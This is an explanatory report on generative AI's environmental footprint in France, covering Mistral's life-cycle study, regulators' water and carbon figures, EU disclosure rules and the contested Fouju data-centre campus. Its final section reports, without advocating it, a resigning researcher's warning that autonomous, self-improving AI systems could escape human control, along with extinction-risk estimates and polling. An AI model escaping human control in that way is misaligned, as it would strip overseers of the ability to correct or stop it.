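In July 2025, five months after the Paris summit, Mistral AI published the results of a life-cycle analysis of its model Mistral Large 2 in a short web article, *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*. Mistral had commissioned the study from Carbone 4, a French climate consultancy, with support from ADEME. Two smaller consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it. Carbone 4 says in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* that no major generative AI company had previously released audited figures covering a model's whole life cycle.

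The regulator Arcep objects in *Intelligence artificielle generative* (2026) that Mistral published only an announcement and no detailed report, so outsiders can't check the study's main assumptions.

### What the analysts counted

The analysts followed the AFNOR method and estimated three impacts: greenhouse gas emissions, water consumption and the depletion of minerals and metals. They used local emissions figures for electricity, as that method recommends. By January 2025, after what Mistral calls 18 months of usage, the totals were:

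- 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent;
- 281,000 cubic metres of water;
- 660 kilograms of antimony equivalent.

Antimony is a scarce metal that analysts use as a common unit for resource depletion, much as they express methane emissions in terms of CO2. They weight each material by how fast people extract it and how much remains, with antimony set at 1. By Mistral's conversion factors, extracting a kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kilograms of antimony, and a kilogram of copper as less than a thousandth of a gram. The 660 kilograms therefore equal the depletion caused by extracting about 280 kilograms of gold. The figure doesn't mean anybody used 660 kilograms of antimony, and it excludes pollution from mining.

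Mistral calls the study a first approximation. Nobody had compiled reliable data on the manufacture of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of AI's computing, so the analysts had to estimate its footprint. Carbone 4 wants Nvidia and other suppliers to disclose more data.

### Training or use?

News outlets disagreed about whether 85.5 per cent of emissions and 91 per cent of water, two figures in Mistral's infographic, covered training alone. The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* attributed both shares to training alone, while TechSpot attributed them to training and use together. TechSpot was right, because the infographic labels this row "Model training & inference", as transcribed by the software developer Willison (2025) in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*. Inference means running the finished model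 to answer requests.

| Stage | Emissions | Water | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data and designing the model | <1% | <1% | <1% |
| Building data centres | <1% | <1% | 1.5% |
| Making, transporting and disposing of servers | 11% | 5% | 61% |
| Running servers for training and inference | 85.5% | 91% | 29% |
| Sending requests and replies over networks | <1% | <1% | <1% |
| Users' devices | 3% | 2% | 7% |

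A seventh stage, the indirect effects of what people do with the model, has no figure, so the totals leave out any emissions that the model's answers helped people avoid or cause.

It is less clear what the totals cover. Mistral introduces them as the footprint of "training" the model, and Arcep assigns all 20,400 tonnes to that phase. But Mistral also mentions usage, and the percentages include users' devices. The 18-month period also includes time before and after the model's release. Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, only six months before the cut-off, so most of the period must have been development.

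Mistral's other figures give a rough upper limit on inference's share of emissions. Each standard reply from Le Chat, its assistant, accounts for 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent and 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent. Even if replies had caused all 660 kilograms of resource depletion, there could have been only about 4.1 billion of them, and they would have emitted about 4,700 tonnes, or 23 per cent of the total. If the model's other uses had a similar ratio of emissions to depletion, training and development caused at least three-quarters of the emissions up to that date. The Decoder misread the row, but it was probably right that training was the largest source.

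A direct answer would be better than this deduction. Willison found it frustrating that Mistral combined training and inference, since people ask about the split in every discussion of AI's energy use. Mistral recommends that companies publish the impact of training and of each reply, but would let them keep inference's share of the total impact private.

### Ten replies a day

The figures for one reply are easier to use. They cover 400 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, which makes about a page of text, and they exclude the user's own device. Someone who gets ten such replies a day receives 3,650 in a year:

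- 3,650 × 1.14 g ≈ 4.2 kg of CO2 equivalent
- 3,650 × 45 mL ≈ 164 litres of water

The average carbon footprint of a French adult was 8.5 tonnes in 2023, and the replies add about 0.05 per cent to that. They also use roughly as much water as a French resident uses at home in a day, although most household water returns to rivers after treatment and much of the water used for the replies evaporates.

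The result depends on what people ask for. The International Energy Agency estimates that generating a six-second video takes about 115 watt-hours (Wh), several hundred times the electricity that Google and OpenAI report for a text answer. Green IT, a French association of specialists in digital sobriety, estimated in 2025 that AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software, cause about 60 times the emissions of a simple chatbot. At that rate, ten agent tasks a day would produce 250 kilograms of emissions a year, or 3 per cent of an adult's footprint. Arcep warns that research on agents is very recent and their developers disclose little, so these figures are only indicative. Still, calculations based on short text replies are becoming a poor guide to how people use AI at work.

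The choice of model also matters. Mistral found that a model ten times larger has about ten times the impact for the same length of answer. PEReN, a state team of experts on digital regulation, tested this for Arcep on the Jean Zay supercomputer, using 22 downloadable models with 3 to 123 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest models used the most electricity, but some models of very different sizes used the same amount. Models that activate only part of their network for each request used 45 per cent less on average than ordinary models of the same size. Storing the parameters with less precision saved another 39 per cent on average. Turning on a "reasoning" mode, in which the model works through intermediate steps, raised consumption by up to 92 per cent on average, and by 849 per cent on one programming task.

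In PEReN's tests, some of the models that used less energy answered as well as those that used more. This supports the French argument for small models better than anything the Paris summit produced. But PEReN could not test ChatGPT or any of the largest models, and it measured only the graphics processors. Leaving out the servers' other processors lowers the total by about a third.

### Google, OpenAI and Meta

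Google and OpenAI also published figures for a single request in the summer of 2025. Google's figures are more detailed than OpenAI's, which come from a blog post by the company's head, Sam Altman.

| | Electricity | Emissions | Water | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 400-token reply | Not published | 1.14 g | 45 mL | Local electricity; includes making the hardware |
| Google, median Gemini text request | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g | 0.26 mL | Emissions reduced by purchases of clean electricity; on-site water only |
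| OpenAI, average ChatGPT request | 0.34 Wh | Not published | 0.32 mL | No method published |

Mistral's and Google's figures are not directly comparable because the companies measured different things. Mistral's published figure is 38 times as high as Google's for emissions and 173 times as high for water. If Google's 0.24 Wh came from electricity with the world's average carbon intensity, 445 grams per kilowatt-hour, it would cause about 0.11 grams of emissions, more than three times the figure Google published. Mistral counts water consumed at power stations and in manufacturing, while Google counts only what its data centres use. Google's figures are also for a median request, which may be much shorter than the page of text Mistral measured. The assistants may still differ in efficiency, but nobody outside the companies can calculate by how much, because Mistral has not published the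 electricity used per reply.

Estimates of the footprint of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B vary widely depending on what they count. Meta reported about 9,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for training, counting only the electricity used by the graphics processors. Carbone 4 estimated 19,600 tonnes over the full life cycle, which is nearly equal to the figure for Mistral's model, though Mistral's has less than a third as many parameters. Comparing Mistral's figure with Meta's own would make it seem that Mistral's model had emitted more than twice as much.

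Comparisons with web searches have the same problem. Arcep cites an estimate that a ChatGPT request uses 50 to 90 times as much energy as a Google search. Another analyst counters that one good chatbot reply can replace several searches, and that advertising auctions account for 15 to 44 per cent of a search's energy use. Arcep finds no consensus. It also notes that search engines with AI summaries often give people both services when they wanted only one.

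### ADEME's opinion and Arcep's water figures

In its formal opinion of July 2026, *IA generative, comment quantifier les impacts ?*, ADEME attributes most of generative AI's impact to electricity used in data centres. Two-thirds of French digital use depends on centres abroad, where electricity is much more carbon-intensive, so France's low-carbon grid reduces the footprint of French users less than they might think. The agency complains that leading developers disclose little about their models' size, energy consumption or location, and wants public authorities to support a common method of measurement.

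ADEME also questions the claim that AI's environmental benefits make up for its footprint. Applications that help the ecological transition are still a minority, and they mostly use different technology from the chatbots and agents that cause most of the impact.

Arcep collects the best regular data on data centres inside France. Its *Annual “Achieving digital sustainability” survey* reported that they directly used 681,000 cubic metres of water in 2023, mostly drinking water, up 19 per cent from 2022. A year later, its *Enquête « Pour un numérique soutenable »* (2026) revised the figure to 674,000 and reported a fall to 575,000 in 2024. Arcep attributed the 2023 peak to building work at older sites. It calls these volumes modest compared with those of industry and farming, but warns that they can cause local conflicts.

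Mistral's 281,000 cubic metres look enormous by comparison, more than 40 per cent of what French data centres used in 2023. But the comparison is invalid for several reasons:

- Arcep surveyed 23 companies that rent out data-centre space, with about 160 centres in 2024, and left out organisations that run centres for their own use;
- its figure covers water that the centres withdrew, while Mistral's covers water consumed, including at power stations and factories;
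- Arcep's figure is for one year in France, while Mistral's covers 18 months and computing in several places;
- the French centres do all kinds of digital work, and nobody has published the share that AI accounts for.

When Arcep added the water needed to generate the data centres' electricity, the total for 2024 rose to 6.5 million cubic metres, more than 11 times the direct figure. Mistral's total, converted to an annual figure, would be about 3 per cent of that, which is a fairer comparison but still a rough one.

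The gap is even wider for carbon. The companies in Arcep's survey emitted 178,000 tonnes in 2024 through their own fuel and electricity. In a joint study, ADEME and Arcep attributed about 13.5 million tonnes to data centres in 2022, because they included equipment manufacturing and centres abroad that serve French users. Both figures are official, so people can cite French government data to make data centres look either harmless or alarming.

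### Why small replies add up to a large total

OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion requests a day, or about 912 billion a year. Arcep multiplied the annual figure by a low estimate of 0.34 Wh per request and a high estimate of 4 Wh. This gives between 310 and 3,650 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, about as much as a town uses at the low end and a city at the high end. The corresponding emissions are between 138,000 and 1.6 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The high estimate dates from 2020, so actual consumption for text requests is probably closer to the low estimate.

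Even 1.6 million tonnes is about 0.003 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Chat is a small part of data centres' workload, which also includes training, video, agents, AI features that companies add to existing products, and computing unrelated to AI. ADEME puts the electricity consumption of all the world's data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. At the world average carbon intensity of electricity, that would cause about 216 million tonnes of emissions, or 0.4 per cent of world emissions. The Shift Project attributes about 15 per cent of data centres' electricity to AI, and ADEME estimates 13 per cent for French uses. Arcep says outsiders can hardly check either figure.

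The forecasts also depend on what they cover. ADEME says that data centres' electricity use could double worldwide by 2030. In September 2026 Green IT predicted that AI's environmental impacts would grow six- or sevenfold between 2025 and 2030, according to Carenews' *Eaux, ressources, climat* (2026). Both forecasts can be right, because AI accounts for only part of data centres' electricity use. If AI uses 15 per cent of the 485 terawatt-hours and its use grows 6.5 times while all other use stays the same, the total rises to about 885, or 1.8 times today's level. Green IT's volunteers counted only the impacts of data centres and of manufacturing AI servers, but they included more kinds of harm than Mistral did. Climate change made up 35 per cent of the impacts in their study, and damage to lakes and rivers from excess nutrients another 23 per cent.

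Efficiency gains have not stopped electricity consumption from growing so far. In 2023, the French data centres in Arcep's survey used 1.46 units of electricity for every unit that reached the computers. In 2024, this fell to 1.42, but their total consumption rose by 12 per cent.

### What developers must disclose

Arcep reports that 84 per cent of AI models come with no environmental information. For most commercial models, outsiders don't know the electricity used in training, the location of the data centres, the type and number of chips or the number of requests. The AFNOR method requires companies to count failed experiments, but Mistral has not said how many it included. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* shows that a developer can keep track of them. It breaks down the computing time behind Moshi, a speech model from the Paris laboratory Kyutai, including failed training runs,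 early experiments and debugging.

The European Union's AI Act requires less than this. Under article 53, developers of general-purpose models must document their models' measured or estimated energy consumption. A developer that doesn't know the figure can instead report the computing resources it used. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but the documentation goes to regulators on request, and the public has no right to see it. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. Arcep considers inference energy use a blind spot of the law, and article 53 doesn't require figures for water or materials.

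The Act's other environmental provisions are weaker. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct, and article 40 provides for technical standards on energy and resource use. The European Commission must report on the progress of both by August 2028.

Data centres face firmer rules. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires those with more than 500 kilowatts of computing power to report their energy use and other environmental indicators to a European database. These reports do not show the footprint of individual AI models, since a centre may run hundreds of services for different customers. In April 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on a possible energy and emissions label for AI services. Arcep wants mandatory disclosure by chip makers and large developers, and will start collecting data from cloud companies for its 2027 survey. Until such rules apply, companies that report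 their full footprint risk looking worse than those that report only part of it.

### Ranking the footprint against other risks

The measurements are most useful for comparing environmental decisions. If Mistral had cut the 20,400 tonnes by a tenth, for example by training on cleaner electricity, it would have avoided the same emissions as 490,000 people each giving up ten replies a day for a year. Policies aimed at developers and data centres are therefore likely to achieve more than appeals to individual users, though ADEME recommends both.

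These estimates offer less support for ranking the footprint as AI's greatest danger. Steel and cement each cause around 7 per cent of the world's CO2 emissions, and data centres would have to grow for many years to come close. Totals can hide serious local harm, since a modest volume of water may be too much for one town in a dry summer, but showing such harm requires measurements at particular sites.

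Better carbon accounting won't settle whether AI's environmental footprint should rank above the risk of an AI catastrophe, because emissions and water figures provide no evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

Regulators worried about dangerous models have almost as much reason as ADEME to want developers' electricity figures. According to The Decoder, regulators may consider energy use under the AI Act when they decide whether a model poses a "systemic risk", a category that covers severe misuse and loss of control. They use it as a rough sign of how much computing went into the model, and so of how capable it may be.

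## Data centres, low-carbon electricity and local opposition, 2025 to 2026

Nuclear power makes French electricity very low in carbon, so officials can make the unusual argument that new data centres are good for the climate as well as the economy. President Macron used this argument when he announced €109 billion of private investment at the Paris summit. By the end of 2026, residents and environmental groups were attacking the argument, particularly at Fouju, a village 40 kilometres from Paris where investors are building one of the largest AI sites in Europe.

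### The case for computing in France

The grid operator, RTE, calculated that generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity in France in 2024 emitted just over 20 grams of CO2 equivalent, compared with a world average of about 445 grams. RTE counts only what power stations emit while running. Including uranium mining and the building of the plants raises the figure, but France still does very well.

The difference matters a great deal for a big site. If a campus drew 1,400 megawatts (MW) all year, it would use about 12.3 terawatt-hours (TWh):

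- at 21 grams per kilowatt-hour, that causes about 260,000 tonnes of emissions;
- at the world average, it causes about 5.5 million tonnes.

The gap of more than 5 million tonnes is over 250 times the emissions Mistral AI reported for its model Mistral Large 2, so no change to a model's software could save nearly as much.

Officials can favour both frugality and expansion because the emissions from running AI are the product of the electricity used per request (*e*), the number of requests (*N*) and the carbon emitted per unit of electricity (*c*). Hosting AI in France lowers *c*, and small models lower *e*. Neither limits *N*, as frugality would.

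France also has electricity to spare. In 2023 RTE expected annual consumption to grow from about 445 TWh to between 580 and 640 TWh by 2035, as cars, heating and industry switched to electricity. It also expected data centres' consumption to roughly triple. But the switch has been slow. Total consumption in 2024 was only about 450 TWh, and RTE has since lowered its forecast. While the surplus lasts, a data centre helps pay for the grid and can use power that nuclear plants would otherwise not produce.

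### Faster connections and permits

Large data centres can wait years for a grid connection, so RTE has created a "fast track" for very large sites close to its 400-kilovolt lines. Planning law is the other obstacle. In October 2023 the green industry law created a status for industrial "projects of major national interest". The state, rather than the mayor, issues their building permits and can have local land-use plans changed to fit them. It can also recognise early that a project has an overriding public interest, one of the conditions for exemption from the rules protecting wild species.

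The government's bill to simplify economic life, presented in April 2024, would extend this status to very large data centres. The Senate passed a version that October and the National Assembly passed its own in June 2025. A data centre could qualify because of its importance to the digital transition, national sovereignty or the ecological transition. The last criterion would write the low-carbon argument into law, and could exempt a data centre from some environmental protections because of its importance to the ecological transition.

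In *Les questions concurrentielles relatives à l’impact énergétique et environnemental de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2025), the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, described data centres as a priority for France and Europe. But it warned that their rapid growth was sharply increasing electricity consumption and carbon emissions and putting more pressure on water, rare metals and land. It thought improvements made possible by AI might offset part of this impact.

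### What clean electricity leaves out

The calculation above assumes that the company would otherwise have built the same data centre in a country whose electricity has average carbon intensity. If it would have chosen Norway, where electricity is also low-carbon, building in France saves almost no emissions. If it would not have built at all, the French data centre adds emissions. Supporters usually assume that demand for computing is fixed and only its location can change. This is plausible for a company that has already ordered its chips, but less so for the whole sector, because cheap power and quick permits lower the price of computing and so encourage people to use more of it (a rebound effect).

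A 1,400 MW campus could also reduce France's electricity exports, since it could use nearly a seventh of the amount sold abroad in 2024. If half of the campus's electricity would otherwise have been exported, and gas plants emitting 400 grams per kilowatt-hour replaced it, those plants would emit about 2.5 million tonnes. That is almost ten times the 260,000 tonnes in the French accounts, and other countries would record it. The European Union caps total emissions from power stations and heavy industry, so some of this increase should lead to cuts elsewhere, but the true figure is probably still well above the French one.

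Low-carbon electricity also does not reduce the footprint of making imported hardware. In a hypothetical example, a data centre running on average world electricity causes 100 units of emissions a year, 85 from power and 15 from making its equipment. In France, the power emissions fall to about 4 units but the equipment emissions stay at 15, so about four-fifths of the new total of 19 comes from factories abroad. If the operator then builds just over five times as much computing capacity, emissions return to 100. Demand for metals also grows about fivefold, because low-carbon electricity does not reduce the amount of metal the equipment needs.

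In *Intelligence artificielle, données, calculs* (2025), the think tank The Shift Project projects that data centres worldwide will emit 920 million tonnes a year by 2030, up to twice France's annual emissions. It expects their emissions to rise by 9 per cent a year despite cleaner electricity, whereas a path to net zero would require them to fall by 5 per cent a year. After five years, emissions would be 54 per cent higher instead of 23 per cent lower. The projected total is still under 2 per cent of current world emissions, but most sectors with a similar share are meant to be reducing their emissions.

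The Shift Project compares an older trend for France with a new one, calculated with and without the projects announced at the Paris summit. It concludes that continuing at the current pace would put the sector's 2030 climate targets out of reach, whether analysts count only emissions on French soil or include those from imported goods. The think tank is also concerned about electricity for other sectors. If the switch to electric cars and heating speeds up, as government climate policy requires, today's electricity surplus will shrink, and data centres will already hold long-term connections to the grid. Their demand, unlike most car charging, is hard to shift from cold winter evenings, when the grid is under most strain.

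Water is a smaller problem nationally, as Arcep's figures show. How much a data centre uses depends heavily on its cooling system. Cooling towers evaporate about 80 per cent of the water they take in, according to Le Fil IA's *L’IA est un défi environnemental pour la planète* (2026), an AI-written news summary of a Senate report. Closed circuits use far less water but generally more electricity, which is usually worthwhile in France because its electricity is low-carbon and its summers are increasingly dry.

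### Campus IA at Fouju

Almost all of these questions come up at Fouju, in the Seine-et-Marne department. The Campus IA project would put about a dozen data centres and a training and support building on a business park of some 70 hectares, according to CNDP (2026), the independent commission that oversees public debate on large projects. Two 400-kilovolt lines would supply the data centres. Xavier Blot, who teaches climate strategy at the business school EM Lyon, puts the cost of the project at €50 billion in *Réduire l’empreinte environnementale et climatique d’un méga centre de données*.

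*Projet Campus IA* (2026), a set of opponents' slides, lists four shareholders: the Emirati investment fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the American chip designer Nvidia, and Mistral AI. The state therefore owns part of the project through Bpifrance. Its prefect also decides on the environmental permits, and the publicly owned grid operator provides the connection. These roles are not improper, but they make it harder for residents to believe that the authorities decided with an open mind.

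The main steps appear in Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from the local group of municipalities:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | France and the United Arab Emirates announce an AI partnership |
| 19 May 2025 | Announcement of a very large data centre in the Paris region at the Choose France investment summit |
| 13 October to 23 November 2025 | Public consultation under the CNDP |
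| 26 January 2026 | Campus IA and RTE sign a fast-track connection contract |
| 30 April to 30 May 2026 | Public inquiry |
| 1 June 2026 | Mistral AI becomes the first client, with up to 200 MW |
| 23 July 2026 | Approval of changes to Fouju's land-use plan |
| 29 July 2026 | Environmental permits |
| 28 August 2026 | Building permit for the first phase |
| September 2026 | Start of work on the first phase |
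| Early 2028 | Planned delivery of the first three data centres |

Sixteen months from announcement to building work is very fast for a site this size. The authorities achieved this partly by holding a single inquiry on the environmental permits, the building permit and the changes to the land-use plan. Three commissioners ran the inquiry and met residents on five days. The local authorities changed the land-use plan through a project declaration, an existing procedure for projects they consider in the general interest.

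The consultation was substantive. It included public meetings, workshops on the environment and jobs, an afternoon with shoppers at a hypermarket, and an online session on digital sovereignty. In that session, residents discussed what needs data centres serve, which is the question the AFNOR specification puts first. But the session took place five months after the announcement at Choose France, when others had already assumed the need. RTE also signed the connection contract 18 days before its own consultation on the power lines ended.

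Campus IA (2025), the developers' consultation file, presents the site as a place for training, research and innovation that would make the region more attractive. These benefits are possible, but they depend on what the partners do beyond running servers. Data centres employ few people for their size once construction ends.

### Power, farmland and the phases

Opponents say the project's planned power is 1,400 MW. France Nature Environnement Île-de-France, a federation of environmental groups, says in GreenVoice's *Non au projet de DataCenter de Fouju (77) !* that the campus would consume the entire output of a nuclear power station. This is somewhat exaggerated, since 1,400 MW is about the capacity of one large reactor and French nuclear stations have at least two. At full power, the site would still account for close to 3 per cent of French electricity consumption.

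For the smaller first phase, Mistral has reserved up to 200 MW, a seventh of the planned total. If it used all of that throughout the year, the electricity alone would cause about 37,000 tonnes of emissions at the French rate, nearly twice the total that Mistral reported for Mistral Large 2 over 18 months. The company could therefore emit more than before, even with some of the cleanest electricity in the world, because it plans to do much more computing.

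The use of land is a more local complaint. The CNDP describes the site as a business park, while opponents call it farmland. Both can be right, because farmers often continue to cultivate land that a municipality has set aside for development. The Climate and Resilience law of 2021 commits France to ending net growth in built-up land by 2050, and 70 hectares is a lot for one group of municipalities to use on a single project. Archaeologists were due to excavate 15 hectares of the site until the end of 2026.

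The leaflet *Stop au "Campus IA"* (2026), which opponents produced for the public inquiry, also warns of water, air and soil pollution. It objects to dividing the project into three phases. Developers of large sites often build in stages for good practical reasons, but the environmental impact can look smaller if officials assess each stage separately. French law requires them to assess the whole project even when its developers split it up.

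The Fouju inquiry did cover the later data centres, two more substations and a wastewater treatment plant, which answers part of the objection. But the July 2026 permits allow the companies to operate only three data centres. By the time officials decide on the others, the substation, roads and first buildings may be in place, which would make refusal much harder.

### Six legal challenges

By 9 October 2026, opponents had filed five legal challenges, four of them recent, according to Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir* (2026). Two weeks later, Blot counted six. The number could still grow, because people can contest a building permit for two months after the developer posts it at the site. In November, Jiménez Arandia, Saliou and colleagues (2026) reported in *Data centers*, for the French outlet Synth, that the fight over data centres was moving into the courts across the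 sector.

The Atlantico article is an opinion piece by an anonymous blogger known as H16, who accuses the opponents of choosing economic decline and fighting progress, wealth and jobs. Its headline exaggerates the legal effect of their challenge. In France, challenging a permit does not stop construction. Opponents must separately ask a judge for a suspension and show that the matter is urgent and that there is serious doubt that the permit is legal. Campus IA may continue to build unless a judge suspends or annuls the permits.

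The legal challenges can still slow the project down, because banks are often reluctant to lend for a building that a court might later rule illegal. If judges find a fault in the environmental study, they can give the developer time to correct it instead of cancelling the permit. The opponents could therefore win in court and get a better study, but still see the same data centres built. Their main disagreement with the developers is over how much computing France needs, and they can't expect a court to decide that.

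### Refusal, a moratorium and sovereignty

France Nature Environnement wants the mayor and the prefect to refuse the project. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, has called for a moratorium on large data centres while the public debates what they are for. It also campaigned against the data-centre article in the simplification bill.

The association's work began in Marseille, where many undersea internet cables come ashore and the American company Digital Realty runs several data centres around the port. With a local collective called Le nuage était sous nos pieds ("the cloud was under our feet"), it investigated who had approved the data centres and what they used. The campaigners objected that the data centres competed for electricity with other projects, such as connecting docked ships to the grid so they can switch off their engines. National averages conceal this kind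 of conflict, because France can have a large surplus of electricity while a particular port lacks the cables and substations to supply everyone. Ships that keep burning fuel in port harm nearby residents, who gain little from a data centre.

La Quadrature du Net also has political objections, including the power of large technology companies and the use of AI for surveillance, so cleaner electricity would not satisfy it. Green IT's volunteers reach a similar conclusion for purely environmental reasons. They told Carenews that no technical fix would solve the whole problem and that persuading users to consume less AI was the only effective short-term solution. One of them, Frédéric Bordage, sees nothing in the industry's business models that points to a reduction, and points out that each new generation of processors draws more power.

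The left-wing deputy Danièle Obono presented a paper on AI's carbon footprint in Parliament in April 2026. According to an accompanying opinion published by the Assemblée nationale, no credible policy to limit AI is possible until developers publish transparent and comparable data on its environmental impact. The opinion recommends that France support AI companies that accept transparency and reduce their impact, as a "third way" between China and the United States. Bouverot had used the same phrase for small, open models. The opinion also calls for a national mission for the *maîtrise* (both "mastery" and "control") of AI. The concern here is AI's growing environmental impact, not the danger of an AI that nobody can control.

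Supporters of digital sovereignty reply that France will use AI whatever happens in Fouju. They argue that without large data centres of its own, French hospitals, companies and ministries will rent computing power abroad, mostly from American companies subject to American law. The emissions from that computing will probably be higher, and France will have no say over the sites. This is a serious argument against a moratorium in France alone, but a weaker one against a moratorium agreed across Europe.

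Fouju is an awkward example of sovereignty, however. Opponents note sarcastically in their slides that Emirati money is paying for a project meant to make France independent. The site would also depend on Nvidia chips, whose export the US government controls. France would still benefit, because its courts and regulators have authority over a site in France and Mistral could train models there. The benefit would be smaller if foreign companies took most of the remaining six-sevenths of the power.

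### The Senate's report of September 2026

During these disputes, the Senate committee behind the 2020 inquiry into digital technology held a new inquiry into AI's environmental footprint. Guillaume Chevrollier and Damien Michallet, of the centre-right party Les Républicains, led it with the Socialist Simon Uzenat. Chevrollier had also worked on the 2020 inquiry. The committee's report is dated 16 September 2026, and its full title calls AI's footprint a challenge for the planet and an opportunity for France and Europe (Sénat's *L'empreinte environnementale de l'IA*).

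According to Archimag's *L'empreinte environnementale de l'IA, un défi pour la planète* (2026), the senators expect AI to use more electricity, water and minerals, but acknowledge that its footprint is hard to separate from that of digital technology in general. Chevrollier said the share of the French population using AI had risen from 20 to 48 per cent between 2023 and 2026. Arcep (2026) gives the same percentages for generative AI but dates the second to 2025, so the growth was faster than he suggested. Le Fil IA adds that the committee found that reliable data on data centres' water and electricity use were still lacking.

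Two of the senators' main recommendations are to locate data centres in France and to develop small, specialised AI models. In favour of France, they cite the strength of its grid and its share of low-carbon electricity, which is 95 per cent, compared with 47 per cent in the United States and 39 per cent in China. LaLIST's *Rapport : L’empreinte environnementale de l’IA* (2026), a notice from the documentation service of the national research council, says the committee also recommends developing frugal AI.

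In the report's best-known claim, the senators say that a transition to sustainable AI is an environmental imperative but "can also become" a source of competitiveness for France. Carbonnet (2026) put this claim in the headline of an article for the Senate's television channel, *Faire la transition vers une IA durable constitue un impératif environnemental*. The claim is carefully worded and is reasonable for the two recommendations above, because a company that runs smaller models on clean and plentiful electricity can save money and emit less.

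Reducing AI's footprint conflicts with supporting French suppliers when a town hall or company decides it doesn't need AI, or when residents refuse a data centre, because these decisions leave the suppliers with nothing to sell. ADEME had been more willing to accept this two months earlier. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Impacts environnementaux de l’IA générative, les principaux enseignements de l’avis de l’Ademe* (2026) explains that the agency considered it urgent to control the growth in use as well as to measure the impact. A senator from Mayenne can recommend data centres in France without choosing where they go, but the recommendation has direct consequences for residents of places such as Fouju. A month after the report came out, Public Sénat's *Faut-il se méfier des data centers ?* (2026) described a revolt over data centres' electricity use, water use and noise that had spread from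 the United States to France.

Catastrophic risk was outside the inquiry's scope. The committee is responsible for the environment and regional planning, so even if it said nothing about extinction, that would be weak evidence that its members had considered the danger and dismissed it. The choice of subject is more informative, because it reflects the head start that environmental concerns had gained in French institutions before 2023. Loss of control over AI was not as natural a fit for any Senate committee.

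## Present harm or possible catastrophe: the French debate of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, eight days before the date on the Senate committee's report, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, he warned that increasingly autonomous AI systems, and eventually models that improve themselves, could escape meaningful human control. Two days later, extinction was back in the French news when a panel in Atlantico's *10% de chances d'être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026), including the essayist Laurent Alexandre and the economist Julien Pillot, discussed whether there was really a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

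Others shared Coxon's concern. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of large American laboratories had asked for international coordination and a slowdown in the most advanced systems, according to *IA avancée : 62,3 % des Français voient un risque existentiel* (Levy, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic repeated the request in mid-September, with support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen backed slower development in her annual speech to the European Parliament. On 21 September, activists from PauseAI, the international movement to which Pause IA belongs, took the warnings to the Parliament in Brussels.

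One of them, Didier Coeurnelle, cited an estimate attributed to Anthropic that the risk of extinction was above 10 per cent. The figure appears to come from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In *AISN #81* (September 2026), the Center for AI Safety reports that he gave it as his personal estimate for the next decade, while judging current models low-risk. It deserves some attention as an expert's guess, but it is neither a measurement nor the company's position.

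### What French people told the pollsters

The British firm Public First questioned 2,094 French adults online between 13 and 15 September, less than a week after Coxon resigned. It was working for Politico, as Loupia (2026), in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*, explains. Levy gives the French results:

| Subject | Answers in France |
|---|---|
| Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | Almost certain 12.2%; substantial 23.5%; moderate 26.6%; none 6.3% |
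| The most advanced models | Suspend development 48.3%; continue 33.4% |
| Letting France fall behind for the sake of safer AI | Accept 42.6%; refuse 40.2% |
| Warnings from inside the laboratories | Sincere 49.2%; marketing 25.4% |

The headline figure of 62.3 per cent adds up the first three answers about risk. The answers did not specify probabilities, so one person may use "moderate" for a 1 per cent chance of extinction and another for a 30 per cent chance. Without the "moderate" answers, the share falls to 35.7 per cent, still more than a third.

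Accounts of the second question differ. Levy describes the option as suspending the most advanced models. Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, an Azerbaijani summary of Politico's article, describes it as slowing AI down to reduce the risks because it has gone far enough. Some people who want a slowdown would presumably oppose a halt, so the 48.3 per cent, which is just short of a majority, may overstate support for what Pause IA wants.

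Levy describes French concern as growing, which a single poll can't show. In an Ipsos survey for AXA, cited in the AI Commission's report, 68 per cent of French respondents wanted a pause. Ipsos and Public First asked different questions, so the two figures don't show a decline either.

Public First asked the same questions of more than 2,000 adults each in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and the United States. The share who saw at least a moderate risk ranged from 55 to 65 per cent, and Loupia notes that Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried than the rest. Support for slowing down ranged from 45.1 to 50.8 per cent. In the United States, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk in a poll covered by Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). French officials have been much more dismissive of extinction than their British counterparts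 were at Bletchley Park, but the French public is about as worried as the British and American publics. A calmer population therefore doesn't explain how French officials rank AI's risks.

France stands out more on whether people would accept their country falling behind in return for safer AI. About 53 per cent of people in Britain and Canada would, roughly ten points more than in France. Among the French, 50.3 per cent of men refused, compared with 31 per cent of women.

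Support for suspension varied less by party. It was 55.8 per cent among voters for the left-wing Nouveau Front populaire alliance, 50.6 per cent among voters for President Macron's Ensemble alliance, and 48.4 per cent among voters for the Rassemblement National. Nineteen months earlier, Macron had invited the industry to plug in its data centres in France.

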